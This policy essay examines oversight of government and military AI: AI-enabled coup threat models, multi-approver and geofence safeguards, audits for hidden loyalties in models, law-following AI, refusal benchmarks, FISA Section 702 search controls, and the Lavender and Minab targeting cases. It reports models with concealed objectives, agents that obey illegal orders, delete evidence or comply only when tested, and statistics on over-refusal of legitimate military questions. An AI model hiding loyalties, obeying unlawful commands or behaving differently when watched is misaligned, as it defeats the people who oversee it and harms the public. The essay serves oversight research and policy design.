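The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the NSA's standards. These centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But their Pentagon contracts make them less independent of the military than of the companies. Private evaluators are similarly dependent on AI companies, which can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out.

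The army will have to run most of the trials, because it has the ranges and the troops. An outside body with its own budget from the legislature could write some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test. It could then send the results to the minister and a security-cleared committee at the same time. Fifty of these trials would be far too few to establish a low failure rate, but if a drone that passed nearly all of the army's own tests failed ten of them, the committee would have good reason to distrust the army's figures.

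## Preventing officials from using AI to seize power

Testing shows whether an AI system does what its operators want, but it gives little protection when the operators want something unlawful. Rulers who break the law have always needed the cooperation of people such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn somebody. If AI does these people's work, rulers may no longer need their cooperation.

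### Martial law in Seoul

At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned political activity, including that of the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Police closed the assembly's gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law when a majority of the assembly's members demand it, so at least 151 of the 300 members had to get into the building and vote.

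Some assembly members climbed the fence to get in. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and a crowd outside got in the soldiers' way. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later. A first attempt to impeach him failed on December 7, when most of his party boycotted the vote. The assembly impeached him a week later by 204 votes to 85, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on April 4, 2025.

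Several officials later described orders they had not carried out. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's defense command, testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he had ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians. Yoon denied giving such orders.

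Some of these witnesses had reason to stress their reluctance. Kwak, for one, faced prosecution himself. Other soldiers obeyed and broke windows to get into the building. But the Constitutional Court also concluded that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Even officers who only hesitated helped, because the assembly's members needed about two and a half hours to gather and vote.

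### Why coups depend on expectations

Coup plotters rarely need the support of the whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why officers outside the plot often stay out of a coup by treating it as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to do what he expects the rest to do. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station. In Seoul, live video of lawmakers climbing the National Assembly's fence gave officers reason to expect that the attempt would fail.

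AI could change this because copies of one model tend to respond alike. If each of 100 officers independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. If 100 copies of a model receive the same order, they will usually either all obey or all refuse. The outcome then depends much less on what people expect on the night of a coup and much more on how a developer trained the model months earlier.

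A president who overthrows his own country's constitution, which scholars call a self-coup, has the advantage of already commanding the armed forces. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992 with the army's support and stayed in power until 2000. Jorge Serrano tried the same in Guatemala in May 1993, but the constitutional court ruled against him, the army withdrew its support, and he lost office within about a week.

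Nancy Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that classic coups had become rarer, while elected leaders more often weakened courts, the press and their opponents step by step. Each step may be legal, or at least arguably so, which means officials may never receive an order they clearly ought to refuse.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. The simplest is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one leader. A leader could end up with such a workforce without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Asking for robots that obey the head of state seems reasonable, because he is the lawful commander-in-chief.

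A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else, such as a company executive, an official or a foreign power. Such a system might pass every test of lawful conduct. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a purpose until a particular signal appears, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

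The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything available to the courts, legislators and rival officials who would try to stop them. This would matter even if the army used no AI. Governments already get some models before the public does, although so far the lead has been weeks rather than years.

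Much of the argument is a forecast. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, and some versions also assume robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues think that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such systems. They also expect fewer organisations to develop frontier models, but that has not obviously happened in the United States, which still had five major developers in May 2026.

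If an agency replaces 100 clerks with software that does whatever its director asks, it loses 100 people who might have objected. This matters even if the software is no smarter than the clerks, so this part of the argument does not depend on a forecast of AI progress.

### Reasons for doubt

Drones need fuel, ammunition and mechanics, and data centres need electricity and staff, so for now there is good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out a coup with machines alone. Davidson and colleagues respond that a plotter would need to automate only part of an army, since small forces have succeeded before. Mechanics are also a weaker check than soldiers, because they do routine work before anyone gives an unlawful order and may never learn of it. But keeping control of a country takes more than briefly holding its capital, and the forecast that AI workers could defeat a general strike is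 among the most distant.

Courts, legislatures and opposition parties can use AI too, perhaps to notice a plot or organise against it. How much this helps depends on the gap between their models and the government's. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous ones. Legislatures often lack both access and expertise. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share powerful capabilities with several branches of government, which would make AI much more useful for resisting a seizure of power.

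The threat is also speculative, since nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup and the scenarios in the literature are hypothetical. Davidson and colleagues reply that good rules take a long time to write and that the relevant capabilities could arrive quickly. They also expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. A speculative danger is a weak reason to adopt safeguards that would cripple an army, but a better reason to adopt safeguards that interfere little with military operations, especially if they also prevent ordinary accidents. For example, requiring a second officer to approve a strike may prevent mistakes such as a mistyped coordinate as well as crimes.

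A determined leader could remove the safeguards, but he would have to do it before he had the extra power, while other people could still see it and object.

### Limits on who can command

Requiring several people to approve an order restores part of the human check. Suppose the approvers decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 5% chance of blocking a lawful one.

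| Approvals needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three approvers to agree stops more unlawful orders and fewer lawful ones than relying on one person's judgment. Requiring all three to agree gives the most protection against an unlawful order, but it would also stop one lawful order in seven, which no army would tolerate for long. These figures are illustrative. The benefit largely disappears if the president can choose and dismiss all three approvers. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more approvers for larger changes in objectives, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders.

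Capping the autonomous force that one person can command would make a plotter recruit more people. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and each of 100 officers controls 100 of them. A general who wants to send 1,000 drones to the capital must persuade ten officers to cooperate. Senior commanders could control large numbers of weapons only through human subordinates, as they do with troops. The drawback is that thousands of drones could no longer act as one swarm at machine speed. Legislators would also have to lower the cap as drones became more powerful, and count civilian robots that could quickly be converted into weapons.

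Geofencing uses a weapon's software to stop it from operating in certain places. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Under their proposal, governments could use these weapons at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, and only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection. Engineers can test such a rule much more easily than a duty to use good judgment. But a capital may need air defence against drones, so somebody must be able to lift the limit, and that person should not be the one who wants to order the weapons' use. A geofence also doesn't prevent surveillance or hacking.

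Davidson and colleagues also want a remote off-switch that people control and that works independently of the AI software. Whoever holds the switch has power over the army, and commanders will worry that a weapon might stop working mid-operation. A US appeals court has accepted a related concern, that a supplier's influence over its own models is a security risk.

### Several suppliers, audits and written rules

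If one supplier has built a hidden loyalty into its weapons, weapons from other suppliers can counter them. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If three drone makers all design their systems with the same company's model, their drones share the model's faults and any loyalty hidden in it. Buying from several companies also does not protect against a president who openly demands obedience from all of them.

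Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in a model before an army uses it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The objective was not loyalty to a person, and a determined plotter might hide one better, but the result suggests that an auditor who can only question a model should not certify it. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to see the training code and the record of changes to it. After the audit, engineers can take a digital fingerprint of the model and use it later to check that nobody has altered the model. This check would not reveal a hidden loyalty that the auditors may have missed.

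Developers also write rules of conduct and train their models to follow them. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models must refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the company wrote the constitution for models on general release, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that it does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. The rule therefore does not cover the models that an official could use to do the most damage.

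Forethought wants researchers to write rules for models used in government and to test them on many borderline cases. At a minimum, the rules would forbid a model to help overthrow the civilian government. The United States already requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but only by executive order. A legislature could go further and require suppliers to show a committee with security clearance the rules they have trained into a military model. The committee could then at least check whether the model is trained to put the law above a commander's orders.

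### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose requiring AI agents in sensitive government posts to refuse unlawful orders, and to refuse unlawful means of carrying out lawful orders. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman", which avoids breaking the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law restrains human officials because they may fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, and that software has no such fears. They imagine a US prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state may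 be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before use and keep those that fail out of certain posts, much as US law keeps many people with criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces.

An AI agent that had to obey every law strictly would be hard to use. O'Keefe and colleagues would begin with the core of constitutional and criminal law, because it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports one worry that automatic compliance could make rarely enforced rules more binding than legislators intended.

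A short list of actions that AI agents refuse to take might be enough to prevent most coups. The list could include stopping a legislature from meeting, defying a final court judgment, and interfering with the counting of votes. The Seoul case shows the advantage of such specific rules. An agent would have struggled to decide that night whether the emergency was real. It could more easily have established that South Korea's constitution lets martial law restrict the press and the powers of the executive and the courts, but not those of the legislature. A short list would still not stop a leader who weakens his opponents by legal means.

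Who interprets the law is a harder question. If the agent relies on its own reading, it may reach conclusions that almost no lawyer shares and act on them in thousands of cases. If it accepts the government's reading, the US president can authorise his own orders by issuing interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful.

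An AI agent that decides whether to obey an order by predicting how courts would rule will fail where courts rarely rule, and many of the laws that bind the executive never come before a judge. US courts have also long deferred to presidents on whether an emergency justifies calling out troops, so an agent that predicted their rulings accurately might obey in the cases that worry people most.

If one judge's ruling in a legal dispute could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, officials would have a strong reason to pressure that judge, and an honest mistake would affect every agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Congress has assigned some election cases to three-judge panels. Even a fast panel would need hours, so the agents need a rule for the meantime. The rule could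 let them take steps that officials can later reverse, such as guarding a building, but not irreversible ones, such as firing on a crowd.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could lawfully require all this, given the president's own authority to interpret the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent may comply while people are testing it and stop when they are not.

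Law-following AI also protects whatever legal order exists. In a state whose ruler controls the courts and writes the laws, it could make repression more reliable. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. After a coup, such models might treat the usurper's decrees as law.

### Do current models refuse?

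No one has published a test of whether the models that armed forces use refuse unlawful orders from their own commanders. The closest evidence comes from tests of commercial models.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models, half American and half Chinese, on 768 written requests each. In 576 of the requests, the user wanted to gain power, make someone else lose it, or both. The other 192 were controls that shifted no power but that models often refuse for other reasons. The models refused 3.1 per cent of the requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of those to make someone else lose it, and 23.6 per cent of those to take it from someone else.

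The models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power when the target was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so they gave at least some help with more than half of the latter. They refused more often in government settings than in the average setting, but the control requests showed a similar pattern, so the models may simply refuse more often on government topics in general. Within each type of request, the amount of power the user already held had no detectable effect on the refusal rate. This is a weakness, because the same plan is more dangerous when the user is a head of state than when the user is a newcomer.

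The requests did not specify any means, and a user could have pursued many of these aims lawfully, so the refusal rates do not show how often the models would obey criminal requests. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent only one message at a time. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent across models, so an official who wants obedience can get much of it by choosing the right model.

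In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested more openly repressive requests. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios, such as building a system to identify the organisers of protests, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro most of them, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code plainly showed a repressive purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores.

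Hall also sets out the case against refusal. A request to streamline content moderation may be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and the model often cannot determine which. A private company that trains its models to refuse such requests is also overruling an elected government. Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build. Anthropic has since started using his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, according to his newsletter, Free Systems. He wants new scenarios to be kept secret from the models, but expects that a powerful official will always find a way around a model's guardrails.

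Other experiments show that AI agents can break rules when someone in authority tells them to. In the simulated purchasing office of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a manager's authorisation completely overrode the agents' rules, and urgency also led agents to break them. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a company's chief executive gave agents illegal instructions, ten times for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, Grok-4 refused half the time, and Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed. The companies were fictional and some of the models are now old, but a general who calls an order urgent and authorised would be applying the same two kinds of pressure.

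Models can also refuse too often. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer legitimate questions about when troops may fire. *WARBENCH* (2026) put models through 136 military scenarios and found that refusing more often was not associated with better compliance with the law of war. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3 per cent of the time and scored 85 per cent on compliance, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent of the time and scored 92 per cent. Some commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which suggests they were reacting to the subject rather than the legality of the order.

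### One order, two ways to fail

Suppose an AI system controls the gates, cameras and security drones around a parliament. The president declares an emergency and orders the system to clear the building and let nobody in until the police have searched it for a bomb. People may die if the bomb is real and the system refuses, but if the president has invented the bomb to prevent a vote, obeying the order would stop the parliament from meeting.

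The police may clear a building during a bomb threat, but nobody may stop the parliament from meeting. A law-following agent could not determine which rule should decide without knowing whether the bomb exists. If two out of three approvers must consent, they might know more, provided one of them is the parliament's speaker and can ask the police what they have found. A geofence that keeps armed drones away from the building would prevent the worst outcome but leave the gates shut. A cap on how many drones one person can command would not help, because a few are enough to close one building. Several suppliers and a clean audit would not help either, because the system is obeying the lawful president.

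Refusal alone is also not enough, because when unlawful orders are rare, most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose the government gives such systems 1,000 security orders a year and two of them are unlawful. Systems that refuse 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 5 per cent of lawful ones will refuse about 52 orders, about 50 of them lawful. Officials will soon assume that every refusal is a mistake and ask for a way to override it. Refusals should therefore go to a person outside the president's control, who can let lawful orders proceed within minutes.

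Narrowing the order would be better still. The system could clear the building but let members meet at another site that the law names in advance. It could also reopen the gates after an hour unless the speaker agrees to an extension. These terms would barely hinder a president responding to a real bomb threat, but he could no longer use a threat as a pretext to prevent a vote.

### Questions for the Autonomous Warfare Command

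The Pentagon's new command for autonomous weapons gives overseers an early chance to ask about these limits. The Pentagon plans to pick a leader for the president to nominate by early January 2027, according to a memo published on December 3 and reported by Defense Daily. There is no public evidence that anyone intends to use the command inside the United States. But it would put many autonomous weapons under one officer, so before the command has them, Congress should settle who can direct them.

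Senators can put their questions to the nominee before they vote on confirmation. They should also ask for evidence that they can check.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How many weapons can one person direct without another person's help? | A diagram of the chain of command, and a trial in which a subordinate refuses |
| Who can send the weapons into action inside the United States? | The legal authority, the geofence settings, and a list of people who can change them |
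| Can the person who gives an order dismiss the people who must approve it? | The rules on appointing and removing approvers |
| Do the suppliers depend on the same AI model? | A list of the models used to design and run each weapon |
| Which comes first when an order conflicts with the law? | The model's written rules, and the results of tests with unlawful and ambiguous orders |
| Who can switch the weapons off? | A demonstration that the switch works without the AI software |

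The Pentagon wants to give the command powers like those of an armed service. If the command bought its own weapons, wrote the rules for them and decided when they were ready, few people outside it could object. Congress could grant the purchasing powers but leave testing, and any change to the limits on domestic use, to someone who does not report to the commander.

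## Supervising AI in surveillance and targeting

Limits on who can command a system mean little if nobody learns how officials use it. When an intelligence analyst wants to search intercepted messages for a citizen's name, a lawyer can approve the search beforehand, and the software can record who searched for whom and why. Auditors can then check a sample of the records, staff can report mistakes, and a court or committee can review the practice months later. Prior approval can prevent harm, but whoever approves a search usually hears only from the person who wants it. Later checks come too late for the first person harmed, but they can reveal that approvals were careless or based on false information.

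### From the Church Committee to a surveillance court

The United States built its system of intelligence oversight after a scandal. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters over two decades and that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with an anonymous letter that King understood as urging him to kill himself. The abuses had gone on under presidents of both parties, and Congress had rarely asked about them.

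The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court. The chief justice picks its 11 members from among federal judges, according to *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the yearly surveillance statistics from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. To wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show one of these judges probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judges have permanent tenure, as Madison wanted, but they normally hear only the government's side.

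### Searching for Americans under Section 702

In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed the need for an individual court order when the target is a foreigner abroad. Instead, once a year the court approves categories of intelligence and rules for handling the data, and US phone and internet companies must then hand over the targets' communications. The number of targets rose from about 269,000 in 2023 to about 350,000 in 2025.

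The agencies also collect the messages that Americans send to a target, and they can search the data for information about those Americans without a warrant. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of the targets, but its searches have caused the most trouble. Improper FBI searches began to increase around 2016, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many staff misunderstood the legal test, which requires a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

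In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The FBI then made staff justify each search for an American before they saw the contents, but let them choose a preset reason from a menu. Staff still ran improper searches in 2020 and 2021 for people arrested at protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

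Software design was partly to blame for the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data. The FBI's tools searched this data unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. Staff could also run a long list of names as one "batch job" with a single justification. In 2021 the FBI made users opt in and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. After these and other reforms, an internal audit found that 96 per cent of searches complied with the rules, HSToday reports.

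| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Main change that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers must approve every batch, and staff who are repeatedly careless can lose access |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval for nearly every search for an American and an audit of each one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

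The first of these counts comes from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the others from the ODNI, whose FBI figures run from December to November. In the year after the 2024 law took effect, Justice Department lawyers found violations in 127 of about 9,089 searches, or 1.4 per cent. The total number of searches is higher than the yearly counts because it includes repeat searches. Of those 127 searches, 68 failed the legal test, including 37 because of typing errors and 18 because they lacked a sufficient factual basis.

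This is a large improvement on searching for 19,000 donors at once. The reforms overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the number of searches had already fallen by more than half in 2023, before Congress acted. Reversing a software default probably helped a lot and required very little money. However, several FBI and Justice Department officials told the department's Office of the Inspector General that staff might be missing threats because they no longer ran searches they should run.

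### Searches that nobody counted

The 1.4 per cent figure covers only searches that the FBI recorded as searches for Americans. FBI staff could also use a "participants filter" to find people who had been in contact with a target and open their messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had not properly counted these searches, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*. The FBI switched the filter off the next month and later restored a modified version. It now records use of the filter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog summarising a report by the federal privacy board. The board has lost most of its members.

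On March 17, 2026, the court reportedly found a wider problem, ruling that search filters had let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records the law requires. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but renewed the programme for another year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Jake Laperruque, a critic of the programme, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that such searches escaped both the audits and the yearly count.

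A fairly small number of unrecorded searches can make the reported compliance rate much higher than the true one. If analysts had run 1,000 unrecorded searches without approval, in addition to the 9,089 searches that auditors checked, the true error rate would have been about 11 per cent. The actual number of unrecorded searches is not public. The law gave the government until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary of it, and by October 27 it had published neither. But eight days after the ruling, it had issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance.

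### A power that outlived its law

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that lawmakers would have to reconsider the power every few years. The section lapsed on June 12, 2026, after the Senate declined to take up a House renewal bill and the House rejected a short extension. The agencies still collect the data because a transitional clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The current order runs until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

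In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that Section 702's lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. So the expiry date has given Congress some leverage without disrupting the agencies much so far. The administration wants a renewal before Democrats take over Congress in January, because Democrats would probably require warrants for more searches, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

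### Judges first, inspectors afterwards

Britain has something close to the warrant rule that American reformers want. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a surveillance warrant, and a serving or retired senior judge must normally approve it before it takes effect. Analysts who want to pick out and read the messages of someone in Britain from a bulk collection need a further warrant, which goes through the same two steps. The judges' office also inspects the agencies afterwards, and a separate tribunal hears complaints.

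Prior approval did not prevent a serious failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence service. In 2019 MI5 admitted that it had stored intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. Ministers and judges had approved its warrants on the understanding that those controls worked. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years.

The Netherlands gives approval and review to separate bodies. Since 2018, a three-member commission made up mostly of experienced judges has had to approve the most intrusive methods before the intelligence services use them. The CTIVD reviews what the services then do, and in 2022 it ordered them to destroy five large datasets they had kept too long. Unlike inspectors from the British office, the CTIVD's inspectors have no earlier approval by their own body to defend.

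The Dutch services complained that prior approval was too slow against hackers who keep switching servers. A temporary law in 2024 therefore moved some of the checks on such investigations from the commission to the CTIVD, which can watch an operation as it runs and order the services to stop. The services can appeal to a court. The same complaint would apply to an AI agent that changes its methods by the minute. The Dutch solution looks reasonable as long as the oversight body can see the operation in time and has the staff to follow it. No published figures allow a fair comparison of the three countries' error rates.

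### When reading everything becomes cheap

These systems mostly control who may collect data and who may search it. They could leave the reading largely unregulated because it was expensive. An agency that wanted to read everything a million people write, at 20 messages a day each and ten seconds a message, would need about 7,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. If a message has 100 tokens and a million tokens cost 10 cents, the model can read the whole day's messages for $200. The price is illustrative, but the agency could easily afford even 100 times as much.

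US agencies may not need to intercept anything, because they can lawfully buy personal data, including records of people's movements, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compared this, in Mother Jones, to a police officer paying a landlord to get into a tenant's apartment. More than two dozen groups wrote to Congress in November that AI makes it cheaper than ever to compile such data and reveal people's "habits, associations, and beliefs", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Some suppliers' contracts forbid this kind of analysis, but they bind only the agencies that signed them.

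The legal definitions may also fail to cover AI. FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" information from the collected data. A model that reads a whole database and lists the 100 most suspicious people might never use a search term for any of them. An agency could then argue that it had run no query and needed no approval, much as the filters stayed outside the rules until the court objected. A better rule would require the agency, whenever software singles out an identifiable citizen, to record why and get the same approval as if an analyst had typed in the name.

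A model can save an agency reading time and still give unreliable results. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the million people, 10,000 innocent people come under suspicion, and checking them properly takes the staff time the agency hoped to save. When the list is used to choose bombing targets, skipping those checks can kill innocent people.

### Twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to rate how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found the system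 right about 90 per cent of the time.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Outsiders have not seen the records that could settle the dispute.

If the officers' figures are right, and reviewers spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names, the whole review took about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. A reviewer who only checks a target's sex cannot catch a male teacher whom the software has mistaken for a fighter.

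Such a check is nominal human review, in which a person formally approves each decision but lacks the time, information or authority to reject a wrong one. It can meet a rule that requires a human in the process while correcting almost none of the software's errors. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, or less than five weeks for 100 analysts. A more serious review was therefore feasible, though an army at war might not have accepted the delay.

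Overseers can use logs to detect reviewers who approve a system's suggestions without properly checking them. The most obvious measure is how long a file is open before the reviewer approves it, but reviewers can leave a file open without reading it, and some targets, such as a missile launcher in a field, need little study. The rejection rate is more informative. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers reject only 1 per cent of its suggestions, they are catching at most one error in ten. Overseers can also add test files that they know to be wrong, with a safeguard to prevent any real strike, and count how many the reviewers approve.

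### The 2026 operations in Venezuela and Iran

US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and for help with targeting in Iran, according to Forethought. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* also reports that the military used Claude in both operations. Claude's exact role in Venezuela is not public. President Trump has credited Section 702, a surveillance authority, with helping the military in both countries, in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). The rules for surveillance therefore also affect what the armed forces know about their targets.

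Much more is publicly known about one strike in Iran. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed a series of preventable failures, including old intelligence, a rushed schedule and too much reliance on AI.

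A US intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Planners used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps draw up target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut much of this work from hours to minutes. After staff cuts, none of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

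Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No public evidence shows that the software chose it without human approval, and the US commander in the region has said that people made the final decisions.

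Most of these details come from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and who could be shifting blame to a machine or another office. The Pentagon's report could help settle this. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published it by October 23. A UN fact-finding mission, which has no power to punish anyone, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

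If the officials are right, longer human review might not have saved the school, because the reviewers would have been studying a false record. A simple software rule could have helped more by keeping each site off the target list until someone had checked recent images of it and signed the record. An investigator could then see who had last confirmed that the building was military, and on what evidence.

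### Logs and automatic flags

Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and to give them the legal status of federal records. It also proposes that software automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Suppliers often cannot do this monitoring because many contracts forbid them to keep any data. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, since they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can read. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, so auditors should rely more on what a system did and which data it used.

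A useful log of a search or a proposed strike would contain:

- the user's identity, purpose and legal authority
- the version of the model and the instructions it received
- each source the model used, with the date when someone last verified it
- the model's answer, including any warning it gave
- each human decision, the reason for it, and the files the person opened first
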